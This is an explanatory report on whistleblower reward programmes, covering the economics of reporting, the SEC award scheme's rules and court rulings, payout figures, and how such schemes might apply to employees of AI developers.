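# Whistleblower reward programmes: how they work, what they achieve and whether they reach AI developers

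## Why employees stay silent, and what a reward changes

A whistleblower reward programme pays people for information about wrongdoing. A whistleblower is usually an insider who sees an employer break the rules and sends a tip to an authority. If the tip leads to a successful case, the whistleblower receives an award, normally a percentage of what the offender pays. Under the regulator's model, an agency investigates the tip, brings the case itself and pays the award. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays 10 to 30 percent of what it collects. Under the private-lawsuit model, the whistleblower sues the offender on the government's behalf and keeps a share of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit.

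Governments pay whistleblowers because insiders know things that outsiders struggle to find out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. Although employees revealed more than either group of professionals, their share is low given that few frauds can go ahead without several employees noticing.

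Employees often discover suspected fraud soon after starting a new role. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) draws on interviews with 26 relators, the legal term for people who bring qui tam suits. Of the 22 who worked for the accused company, 16 came across the suspect practice after joining the firm or being promoted. Eighteen first tried to fix the problem internally. Superiors told 12 to drop the complaint and do as instructed, which left them to go along, leave or report to someone outside.

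The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* describes a 2024 survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. About a third of those who knew of misconduct had told nobody. Among the Americans who stayed silent, 43 percent feared for their jobs and 35 percent doubted that anyone would act on a report.

### What reporting costs

Employees have good reason to fear retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 employees (82 percent) who revealed a fraud under their own names said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their duties change significantly. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample of relators. More than a third said they were fired, about 16 percent said they were harassed, and only 21 percent described no retaliation. These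 accounts come from the relators' own lawsuits, in which plaintiffs have an incentive to stress mistreatment.

To avoid that problem, Dey and colleagues also searched public records for up to 1,168 whistleblowers and compared them with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who held similar positions at the same firm. The whistleblowers earned $5,500 to $6,500 a year less, or roughly 7 to 9 percent, and the gap was still there ten years after the lawsuit. The loss fell mostly on rank-and-file staff. The true loss may well be bigger, because the researchers inferred income from each person's neighbourhood, and someone who took a large pay cut but didn't move would show little loss.

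Reporting also ruins some people, which an average does not show. Of the 26 relators in the pharmaceutical interviews, all of whom had won their cases, half reported stress-related illness. At least eight of the 22 insiders among them described devastating financial consequences, and one lost two houses, several cars and all their retirement savings. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry afterwards. Nearly every relator needs a private lawyer, and some of those interviewed travelled to meetings with government investigators at their own expense.

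*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) uses game theory to explain why staff in Britain's National Health Service so rarely back a co-worker who raises the alarm. Anyone who corroborates a report has to give evidence, which draws attention to their own conduct. So even when management organises nothing, colleagues who privately believe the report keep quiet, and some file complaints of their own so that the reporter looks like a troublemaker.

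For employees of AI developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, equity may be the largest loss they risk by speaking up. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll of AI workers in which, among those who had kept a concern to themselves, 40 percent feared losing equity and 42 percent feared an industry blacklist. A marketing agency ran the poll, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but both fears fit what is known about pay and hiring in the field.

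### Many witnesses, one payer

Reporting also has some benefits for the employee. It can protect them from blame when the scheme collapses, which five of the 26 pharmaceutical relators gave as a motive, and it can bring the relief of having acted. But most of the benefit goes to the taxpayers, investors or patients whom the misconduct was hurting. This is a free-rider problem, because others gain from a report without sharing the burden of making it.

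The problem gets worse when several people know. *Let George Do It* sets out a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma. One report is enough to end the harm, and every witness wants it to end but would rather somebody else reported. Suppose, for example, that each witness values the end of the harm at twice what they would lose by reporting. With two witnesses, each reports with a probability of 50 percent in equilibrium, so there is a 25 percent chance that nobody does. With ten witnesses, each reports with a probability of only about 7 percent, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 46 percent. Corporate fraud is usually a harder case still, because a witness's own share of the public gain is far smaller than what they would lose by reporting, so they have no self-interested reason to report.

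In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) tested for this effect in a laboratory. Close to 60 percent of insiders reported when nobody else could. The share fell to 20 percent when another insider could also report and altruism was the only reason to do so. There was no such fall when reporting also served the insider's own interest. If this carries over to workplaces, an award gives each witness a reason to report without waiting for the others, as well as compensating those who would have reported anyway.

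### The arithmetic of an award

A simple model shows how large the award has to be. Let *p* be the chance that a tip leads to a successful case, *S* the monetary sanctions that the authority then collects (fines, repaid profits and interest), *a* the whistleblower's share and *L* the expected personal loss. Reporting pays financially when

*p* × *a* × *S* > *L*.

In an example with invented numbers, an employee has $2 million at stake and a 30 percent chance of losing it by reporting, an expected loss of $600,000. If the tip has a 5 percent chance of success and the award share is 20 percent, each dollar of sanctions adds one cent to the employee's expected award, so sanctions must reach $60 million for the employee to break even. Doubling the chance of success halves that figure to $30 million. If the share instead rises to 30 percent, the top of the SEC's range, the figure falls only to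 $40 million.

Employees who dislike risk, or who have commitments such as a mortgage, will also want better odds than they need to break even on average. The employee in the example has a 1 in 20 chance of a $12 million award and otherwise receives nothing.

Delay raises the break-even sanction further, because the employee bears the loss long before receiving any award. The pharmaceutical cases took 4.9 years on average from filing to closure. If our employee discounts future money at 10 percent a year, an award five years off is worth 62 cents on the dollar, and the break-even sanction rises from $60 million to about $97 million.

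Dey and colleagues put the expected reward from a qui tam suit at about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for about 21 years. That looks adequate for the average relator in their data, but it would look small to someone with $2 million in shares. Most of the successful relators whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed thought the money had not been worth what they went through, even though they received a median of $3 million after fees and taxes.

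Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, builds a similar but fuller model and concludes that young employees of a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers close to retirement, because they have more career to lose. But Givati's earlier paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), allows for false reports and finds that the best reward does not always rise with what the whistleblower stands to lose. One possible reason is that a reward large enough to persuade a very frightened honest witness will also tempt a dishonest one.

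The discussion so far leaves out conscience. All 26 pharmaceutical relators denied that money had been their motive, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found an apparent moral motive in at least 87 percent of its cases. But both samples consist of people who reported successfully, and Beri and Baker drew theirs from lists of famous whistleblowers. These may be the people who least need an award. A reward has to persuade people who stay silent, and neither study could interview many of them.

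The model can take in conscience as a sum *M*, the amount that doing the right thing is worth to the employee:

*p* × *a* × *S* + *M* > *L*.

If *M* is $200,000, the break-even sanction in the example falls from $60 million to $40 million. *M* will vary with the offence. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research in which material incentives mattered more when the misconduct seemed minor and so gave people little inner motivation to report it. The formula also assumes that the offer of money doesn't change *M*, but some researchers suspect that payment weakens the moral motive, an effect known as crowding out.

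A reward can also distort when employees report, because warning the compliance department early may prevent the offence and with it any award. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* models this incentive and finds that a large enough reward leads most employees to skip the internal warning. Dey and colleagues looked for this shift in real lawsuits after court decisions raised the potential payoff. They found no drop in the share of whistleblowers who had gone to their employer first.

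### Protection, anonymity and payment

Proposals to help whistleblowers tend to bundle together three remedies that work on different parts of the inequality.

Legal protection lowers the expected loss from reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines it as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation, which covers dismissal, demotion, harassment and other punishment for reporting. If our employee could count on recovering half of any loss, the expected loss would fall to $300,000 and the break-even sanction to $30 million. In practice, the employee has to prove that the report caused the punishment, and courts cannot make colleagues friendly or make a rival firm hire the employee. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, brought more employees forward. The employees' share of revelations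 fell from 18 to 13 percent. Because there were so few cases and several other reforms arrived at the same time, this is only weak evidence against protection, but it does count against the idea that protection is enough.

Anonymity makes the loss less likely. In the example, cutting the risk from 30 to 10 percent lowers the break-even sanction to $20 million, a bigger improvement than any realistic change in the award share would bring. But it is easy to guess who reported when only four people attended the meeting. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, which makes guessing and ostracism easier.

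A reward increases what an employee gains by reporting, and there is some evidence that this leads more employees to report. Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare, where fraud can lead to a qui tam award because the government is a big customer, with industries where such awards are rarely available. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in the other industries. The gap remained after controlling for regulation and for how hierarchical the industry was, although healthcare differs from other industries in more ways than these two controls capture.

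Payment depends on *S*, so even a 30 percent share is worth nothing where no authority can impose a monetary sanction. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could end humanity. But he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. A scheme that pays a share of penalties would pay nothing for such a warning, however well founded. Protection and anonymity could in principle still help.

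### Detection and deterrence

Supporters claim that rewards improve detection by bringing in more useful reports, and that they deter misconduct because would-be offenders expect an insider to report them. These two claims need separate evidence.

The number of cases caught cannot show both whether a reward improves detection and whether it deters fraud. Suppose there are 100 frauds a year and the authorities catch 20 percent of them. A new reward doubles the detection rate to 40 percent, and the fear of exposure halves the number of frauds to 50. The authorities still catch 20, so the number of cases stays the same even though the harm has halved. A rise in cases is also ambiguous, since it may mean better detection or more fraud.

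More reports need not mean more deterrence. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018, *Whistleblower Protection*) found that protecting whistleblowers increased reporting, but some of the extra claims had no merit, prosecutors had less reason to investigate, and deterrence improved less than intended. Similarly, in Ercole's model, job protection produces more reports, but management upholds the same share of them. Rewards could in theory make the problem worse. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* concludes that where retaliation is severe, larger rewards have to come with tougher penalties for false reports. Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that the choice between agency awards and qui tam suits also matters, because court proceedings can help screen out poor information.

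Studies of tips, lawsuits and settlements, like that of Dey and colleagues, are therefore mostly about detection. Studying deterrence requires comparing how companies behave when a reward law covers them and when it does not. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes one such study, in which the accounting researcher Heemin Lee compared companies exposed to state qui tam laws with others and found signs that the laws help to deter fraud.

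## The SEC award scheme: from tip to payment

The SEC's scheme grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, and Bernard Madoff's fraud showed why the agency needed it. In December 2008 Madoff, a New York investment manager, confessed that the profits he had reported to clients for decades were fictitious. The SEC's inspector general later counted six substantive complaints about him that the agency had received since 1992. One came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had worked out that the reported returns could not be genuine and who sent three versions of his complaint. Staff looked into Madoff several times and missed the fraud, so the SEC's handling of tips was at least as much of a problem as a shortage of them.

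Congress addressed both problems in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. Section 922 of the Act added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 21F obliges the SEC to pay whistleblowers whose tips meet certain conditions, and Congress also told the agency to open an office to deal with them. The SEC could already pay for tips about insider trading, but only at its discretion, and in two decades it had paid five people a total of $159,537. Congress modelled the new scheme on a 2006 reward scheme for tax tips, according to Judge Rogers (2026) in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many award disputes.

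### Following one tip

Suppose a sales manager at a listed software company discovers that executives are recording sales that never took place. To become eligible for an award, she sends the SEC a form called a TCR (tip, complaint or referral) and declares under penalty of perjury that its contents are true to the best of her knowledge. If she first tells SEC staff another way, such as by phone, she then has 30 days to send the form.

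A whistleblower can stay anonymous only if a lawyer files for her. The lawyer checks her identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and deals with the SEC on her behalf. The SEC learns her name before it pays her but doesn't publish it. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) describes an order from April 2026 that named neither the whistleblower nor the firm, which is the agency's usual practice.

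The SEC then decides whether to investigate. Any investigation is confidential, and the manager has no right to progress reports and cannot continue the case if the agency drops it. Staff may ask her to explain documents or suggest witnesses.

If the case ends in monetary sanctions above $1 million, it becomes a covered action and the SEC posts a notice on its website. The manager then has 90 calendar days, according to the SEC, to claim an award on a separate form. She or her lawyer has to watch for the notice, possibly years after sending the tip. The D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a claimant who had missed the deadline. Claiming for every posted case is risky, because the SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims. It barred five people in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

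SEC staff review the claim and send the manager a preliminary determination recommending an award or a denial. She can ask to see the record and object in writing before the commissioners issue a final order. Staff use a shorter process for the weakest claims, where their preliminary decision becomes the final order unless the claimant contests it. A batch of the SEC's *Preliminary Summary Dispositions of the Office of the Whistleblower* (2025) became final in this way on 30 September 2025.

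A claimant who loses has 30 days to take the case to a federal appeals court. The court can review a refusal to pay, but not the size of an award that falls between 10 and 30 percent. It also will not normally consider an argument that the claimant did not first make to the SEC. In spring 2026, the D.C. Circuit declined for that reason to consider potentially important arguments in two cases. One argument was that the SEC's rules were narrower than the law Congress had passed.

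The process takes a long time. Desiree Fixler's *Petition for Review* (2026) concerns the asset manager DWS, where she had been head of sustainability. The SEC brought its case against DWS in September 2023. In November 2024, SEC staff recommended denying Fixler an award. The commissioners confirmed the denial in April 2026, and only then could she go to court. The final order came 31 months after the SEC brought its case, not counting the time spent on the investigation.

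The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress set up for the purpose. Offenders' payments finance it. When its balance is below $300 million, the SEC can top it up with money from sanctions not set aside for victims. An award therefore does not normally reduce what defrauded investors get back, and the SEC does not need Congress to appropriate money for each one. The fund paid out $170 million in the year to September 2025 and held $318.5 million at the end.

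### What the tip has to be

The calculation in the previous section used a 5 percent chance of an award, which combines several separate chances. Suppose the SEC pursues one tip in five, half of those cases end in sanctions above $1 million, and half of the whistleblowers in the successful cases meet all the conditions for payment. The overall chance is then 20% × 50% × 50%, or 5 percent. An employee can do little about the SEC's priorities, but she can learn the conditions before she acts. If she were sure of meeting them, her chance would double to 10 percent, and the sanctions she needs to break even would halve.

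The submission must be **voluntary**. The manager has to submit her information before the SEC asks her about the subject, and before Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or one of the securities industry's self-regulatory bodies asks her about it as part of an investigation. A request counts even if she was free to refuse it. The SEC designed the rule to get people to come forward early instead of waiting for an investigator to contact them. If she volunteered the same information to one of the other authorities before the SEC contacted her, her submission still counts as voluntary. It does not count if she already had a legal duty to report to the SEC.

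The tip must contain **original information**, which means it must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and be new to the SEC. Analysis of public data can qualify, so someone like Markopolos could claim an award without having worked for the firm they report. Repeating a newspaper story does not qualify unless the whistleblower was its source. Nor does information that the SEC first received before 21 July 2010, the day Dodd-Frank became law. The law firm Proskauer describes a 2022 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial of an award to a man named Ross for this reason.

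**The tip must have "led to" a successful action.** A tip can meet this condition by causing the SEC to open an investigation, reopen one or look into different conduct, if the eventual case rests at least partly on what the tip described. If the SEC is already investigating the matter, the tip has to contribute significantly to the outcome. One recent award went to a person who joined an investigation late but explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas.

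To earn an award, a tip must have a fairly direct link to the SEC's case. Willkie's *Court denies whistleblowers' claims in FCPA action* (2022) describes two people who told the SEC about improper conduct by competitors of the drug company Novartis. They argued that their information had eventually led the agency to Novartis, which settled in 2016, but the D.C. Circuit refused them an award. Jonsson's *SEC Whistleblower Award Denial Risks Agency's Ability to Recover Investor Funds* (2025), published on a site that campaigns for whistleblowers, describes a harsher refusal. A defendant had misrepresented their finances, and a whistleblower's evidence of this revived a penalty that the SEC had waived. The SEC refused an award because the tip had produced no new charges or relief. That seems a poor incentive, since the tip directly affected how much the government could collect.

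An employee who reports internally can also meet the "led to" condition if the company passes the allegations to the SEC, but she must send the SEC the same information herself within 120 days. In *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered a claimant who had missed this deadline. Doe complained internally about misconduct, the company reported the allegations to the government, and the SEC investigated and recovered a penalty. Doe contacted the SEC only afterwards and received nothing. The court accepted the SEC's refusal to make an exception because every claimant she cited as a precedent had sent information to the SEC before it acted.

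**Sanctions above $1 million, and money collected.** The SEC uses the amount *ordered* to decide whether a case qualifies and the amount *collected* to calculate the award. An order for exactly $1 million brings the whistleblower nothing, while an order for $1.1 million brings between $110,000 and $330,000 if the offender pays it in full. A large order may also bring nothing if the offender is bankrupt. The whistleblower who helped with the subpoenas was granted an award but received no payment, because the SEC had not collected any money by the time of the final order. Awards also cover money collected later. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2025), for example, refers to a percentage of sanctions "collected or to be collected".

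**Related actions.** A whistleblower can also claim 10 to 30 percent of what certain other authorities, such as the Justice Department, collect in actions based on the same original information. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2025) deals with one such claim. These actions can be worth more than the SEC's own case. If the SEC collects $2 million and the Justice Department collects $50 million, a 20 percent award rises from $400,000 to $10.4 million. But the whistleblower can claim a share of the related action only if the SEC's own case is above the threshold. If the SEC had ordered only $900,000, the whistleblower would have received nothing from the $50 million under this scheme.

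Some other agencies have their own reward schemes. In 2022 the SEC proposed to pay for certain actions that might otherwise fall under one of them. The law firm Carlton Fields reports that the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, wanted to avoid putting some whistleblowers at a disadvantage, while Commissioner Hester Peirce called the proposals an imprudent use of resources. The SEC adopted the change later that year. It now pays if the other scheme is not comparable to its own or if the award would be no more than $5 million, but nobody can collect twice for the same action.

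### Who cannot collect, or has to wait

Lawyers usually cannot claim an award for what they learn from clients, since clients would otherwise stop confiding in them. The exception is information that the professional rules allow a lawyer to disclose. ABA Journal's *Lawyer who reported suspected wrongdoing can't collect whistleblower award, DC Circuit says* describes an in-house lawyer whose tip led the SEC to investigate the lawyer's own company. The court upheld the refusal to pay because the lawyer had learned of the suspected fraud while representing the company and the state's rules did not permit the disclosure.

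The SEC also restricts awards for people whose job is to find or deal with misconduct. They include compliance officers, internal auditors, outside investigators, the accountants who audit the company's books, and directors or officers who hear about a problem from somebody else. Otherwise, a compliance officer might take an employee's complaint straight to the SEC and collect the award instead of fixing the problem.

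These people can still qualify in three situations. They may go to the SEC at once if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise they must wait 120 days after telling the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their own supervisor. If those people evidently knew already, the 120 days run from when the whistleblower found out. Auditors of a company's accounts are also barred where a tip would conflict with their own legal duties to report.

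So 120 days is a deadline for some employees and a waiting period for others. If the sales manager reports a suspected violation to the legal department on 1 March and files with the SEC by 29 June, the SEC will treat her tip as if it arrived on 1 March. A compliance officer who makes the same internal report normally has to wait until 29 June to file. An employee whose job combines both kinds of work could easily follow the wrong rule.

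Taking part in the misconduct does not disqualify a whistleblower. The people who know most about a fraud have often helped to carry it out, so excluding them all would lose some of the best witnesses. But the SEC pays nothing to anyone with a criminal conviction related to the case. When it calculates an award, it also excludes any sanctions the whistleblower has to pay and any imposed on a company mainly for conduct the whistleblower planned, directed or started. This prevents the ringleader of a fraud from profiting by reporting it. Employees of law enforcement bodies and close relatives of SEC staff are also ineligible.

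### Setting the percentage

The range of 10 to 30 percent applies to all the whistleblowers in a case together. If two people qualify, they share one award, which the SEC divides mainly according to whose information mattered more and who reported first. This gives people a financial reason to report early, which counters the temptation, described in the previous section, to let somebody else go first.

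Under a rule that took effect in December 2020, the SEC presumes that a whistleblower should receive the maximum award, 30 percent of the money collected, if that is unlikely to exceed $5 million. This covers collections of up to about $16.7 million. The presumption applies only if the whistleblower did not delay unreasonably, take part in the misconduct or interfere with internal reporting. The SEC can depart from it if the whistleblower gave only limited help or if the maximum award would go against the public interest.

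The presumption makes small awards more predictable, but they remain small. A 5 percent chance of a $5 million award is worth $250,000 on average, well below the $600,000 that the employee in the earlier example could expect to lose.

In larger cases, and in those where the presumption fails, the SEC weighs the following factors.

| Factor | Effect | What the SEC considers |
|---|---|---|
| Significance of the information | Raises | How much it mattered to the case, often the most important factor |
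| Assistance | Raises | Explaining transactions, identifying witnesses and documents, helping in litigation |
| Law enforcement interest | Raises | Continuing harm to investors, or conduct abroad that staff would struggle to detect |
| Internal reporting | Raises | Use of the employer's own compliance system, which is optional |
| Unreasonable delay | Lowers | Eight reductions in the year to September 2025 |
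| Culpability | Lowers | Taking part in the misconduct or profiting from it; four reductions |
| Interference with internal reporting | Lowers | Undermining the employer's compliance system; no reductions |

The SEC is not allowed to lower an award percentage just because the resulting sum looks too big. It publishes no formula for combining the factors, so a potential whistleblower can only guess where in the range an award would fall.

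The case of Merrill Lynch, the brokerage owned by Bank of America, shows how much money depends on that judgment. Brokers must set aside customers' cash so that customers can get it back if the firm fails. Between 2009 and 2012 Merrill used complex options trades to shrink the amount it had to set aside, and spent the difference on its own trading. It settled with the SEC in June 2016 for $415 million. In March 2018 the SEC awarded two whistleblowers nearly $50 million between them and a third more than $33 million. The whistleblowers' lawyers, not the SEC, identified the company as Merrill.

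The three awards add up to $83 million, or 20 percent of the settlement. The SEC could have set the total anywhere from $41.5 million to $124.5 million. Because it redacts its orders heavily, outsiders cannot tell why it chose the midpoint.

The basic terms, including the 2020 presumption, were still in place in the SEC's February 2026 report. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets and runs a similar scheme, has since adopted the same presumption. Cohen Milstein's *CFTC Proposes Amendments to Whistleblower Award Determinations* (2026) describes the June 2026 proposal, and Newsroom America reports that the CFTC later approved a final rule.

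A whistleblower cannot count on the rules staying the same between the tip and the payment. Jarvis (2025), in *Justices Deny SEC Whistleblower Award Calculation Appeal*, reports on two people who helped uncover what they called the largest fraud in Texas history. They argued that the SEC had reduced their awards by applying a rule change retroactively. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in October 2025.

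### Protection from retaliation

Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers sue an employer who punishes them. An employee who wins can get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The SEC can also take action against the employer, and its Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, including by contract. An employee is protected if they reasonably believed that the conduct broke securities law, even if they receive no award and the SEC never brings a case.

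Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation depends on whom the employee told. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, complained to senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had not contacted the SEC when the company fired him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The agency has since changed its rules to match, and employees must now have reported to it in writing before the retaliation.

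Employees of listed companies who report only to a manager still have the weaker protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, a deadline that Somers missed, and can recover their lost pay. Employees protected by Dodd-Frank can sue directly, normally have years to do so, and can recover twice their lost pay.

Under the award rules, the SEC may raise the percentage for an employee who goes to the compliance department first. If she files with the agency within 120 days, it treats her as having reported on the day she went to compliance. But under the ruling, if the company fires her on day 30, before she has filed, she has no claim under Dodd-Frank. Our sales manager would do better to file with the SEC and tell the legal department on the same day, because she would keep the credit for reporting internally and have the stronger protection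 from the start.

Employees who go to the press have even less protection. In 2011, an appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley does not cover disclosures to the media (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Whistleblowers not protected for leaks to the media*). The employer may also sue. In a case covered in Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), a company accused a former employee of breaching confidentiality agreements, and a federal judge in Illinois held that giving confidential corporate information to the media was not protected whistleblowing.

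### Telling a journalist first

People who go to a journalist first can also lose the award. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled against an anonymous man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He went to the SEC with the same information only when its investigation was well under way, as Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports.

The fullest account is *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers* (Jones, 2026). Jones is a critic of the decision and is fighting a separate whistleblower case in Florida. According to Jones, the journalist helped bring the evidence to federal investigators, and an SEC official then urged the journalist to have the man file a complaint. The court accepted that the man's disclosure had started the investigation, but ruled two to one that his own later submission had contributed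 nothing to the case, so he failed the "led to" condition.

Section 21F rewards a person who provided original information to the SEC "that led to the successful enforcement" of an action. The dispute is over whether it is enough that the information led to the case, or whether giving it to the SEC must also make a difference. The wording does not obviously settle this. Under the first reading, the man should have qualified, since the case began with what he knew. Under the second, he came too late, because the agency already had the substance from somebody else. *Whistleblower Says SEC Rule Shift Cost Him Bounty* (Foretek, 2026) described a D.C. Circuit panel that appeared split in May over the claim of a tipster who also went to the press first, and who may be the same man.

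The same court had dealt with a whistleblower who went to the press first in April 2026, in the opinion by Judge Rogers, but there the problem was the "voluntary" condition. The man had exposed a large company's misconduct in the news media, and the coverage led the SEC to open an investigation. A congressional committee asked him for an interview within days, and the SEC contacted him in the following months. He cooperated with both, but he filed his TCR form more than eleven months after the SEC first contacted him. By his account, no lawyer had mentioned a possible award until he hired a new one. The court agreed with the SEC that his submission was not voluntary, because the authorities had asked first.

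Rogers rejected the man's argument that the SEC was penalising speech to the press, because he had been free to tell the SEC first or to tell it and a journalist at the same time. But the court told the SEC to reconsider his request for a waiver and explain its decision properly. The SEC can waive its rules in the public interest and had done so for earlier claimants, yet it had dismissed his request in a footnote. In August 2026 he asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review of the D.C. Circuit decision.

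The SEC has reasonable grounds for its position. A journalist may hold a story for months or leave out details that investigators need, and publication can warn offenders to destroy evidence. Rewarding people who go to the agency promptly gives them a reason to avoid those risks, and the rule is easy to follow. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who argued the April case for the whistleblower, objects that press disclosures have led to massive recoveries and that the September decision will discourage such disclosures. But a whistleblower can file with the SEC and then call a reporter, so the rule need not discourage anyone who knows about it.

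Many people don't know about the condition when they act, because an employee who has never thought about becoming a whistleblower is unlikely to have read the rules. The condition can't influence what these people do, and it means that the government benefits from their information while they bear the consequences of revealing it. Publicity about the two rulings may help a little, as might wider use of the SEC's power to make exceptions.

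Other courts may still rule differently. National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* describes two joined cases that were before the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, in March 2026. The SEC had found the whistleblowers' reports on its own and used those, instead of their TCR forms, as the basis for opening its investigation. It then refused the whistleblowers awards. A decision in their favour could create a conflict between two federal appeals courts, making the Supreme Court more likely to take up the question.

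## What the SEC scheme has paid out and whether it has reduced fraud

The SEC has awarded more than $2 billion since its first award in 2012, but the amount varies enormously from year to year. The table covers six fiscal years, each ending on 30 September. The figures for 2021 to 2025 come from the SEC's annual reports to Congress, and those for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

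| Fiscal year | Tips | People awarded | Total awarded | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,200 | 108 | $564 million | $5.2 million |
| 2022 | 12,300 | 103 | $229 million | $2.2 million |
| 2023 | 18,400 | 68 | almost $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | – | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

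According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the total awarded in 2024 was the third highest in the scheme's history. In 2025 the SEC made awards to one more person, but the awards were smaller on average, and the total was less than a quarter as large.

A single award can make up a large share of a year's total. In May 2023 the SEC awarded $279 million to one whistleblower, almost half of that year's total. Without it, the average award for 2023 would have been about $4.8 million. In 2025 the largest award that the SEC singled out in its annual report was about $12 million, shared by several people, and made up a fifth of the total.

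In 2026 the SEC awarded more than twice as much as in 2025, and to more people than in either of the two previous years, but the total was still far below those of 2021 and 2023. These figures only partly support the view of Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, that the SEC is becoming stingier. Whistleblower Network News had counted only 25 recipients and $88 million by August, so roughly 40 more people and another $70 million must have followed in the last weeks of the fiscal year.

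The totals in the table also differ from the cash whistleblowers received, because the SEC pays awards after it orders them, sometimes long after. In fiscal 2025 it ordered about $60 million in new awards but paid out $170 million. Most of that money was for awards ordered in earlier years, and the amount the agency still owed fell by about $105 million.

### The chances of a strong tip

An employee with good evidence has a much better chance of an award than the average success rate of about 1 in 560 for 2025. That rate is the year's 48 recipients divided by its 27,000 tips.

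Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, according to the SEC, and more than 14,000 the year before. Without their tips, the rate improves to about 1 in 310. Total tips rose by 8 percent between 2024 and 2025, but tips from everyone other than these two rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

Most people who received awards in 2025 had also sent their tips years earlier, when the SEC received far fewer. In fiscal 2018, for instance, it received about 5,300, and 48 awards would be about 1 for every 110 of those tips. This is only a rough indication, because the time between tip and award varies from case to case. When tips are rising quickly, comparing one year's awards with the same year's tips makes the odds look worse than they are.

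The quality of tips also varies. Anyone can fill in the form, including an investor who has lost money to a scam and knows only what the SEC could find on the scammer's website. In 2025, 28 percent of tips alleged market manipulation and 27 percent alleged fraud in the sale of investments. Only 11 percent concerned companies' disclosures and accounts, the category the sales manager in the previous section would have chosen. These shares are approximate at best, because tipsters pick the category themselves and the two prolific senders may have distorted the figures.

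An employee with documents and direct knowledge should therefore have a much better chance of an award than the average tipster. Outsiders cannot work out how much better, because the SEC keeps tips confidential. The earlier example assumed a 5 percent chance, which is 28 times the crude rate for 2025. That is a reasonable guess for a good tip, but nobody has measured the actual chance.

Research on an older set of complaints suggests that insiders strengthen cases. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched employees' complaints to the US government with enforcement actions over misstated accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, the authorities started proceedings sooner and obtained larger penalties. In the earlier inequality, a good insider may raise the sanctions *S* as well as the chance of success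 *p*. But a large and blatant fraud is likely to produce both a whistleblower and a heavy penalty, so some of the difference probably reflects the type of fraud.

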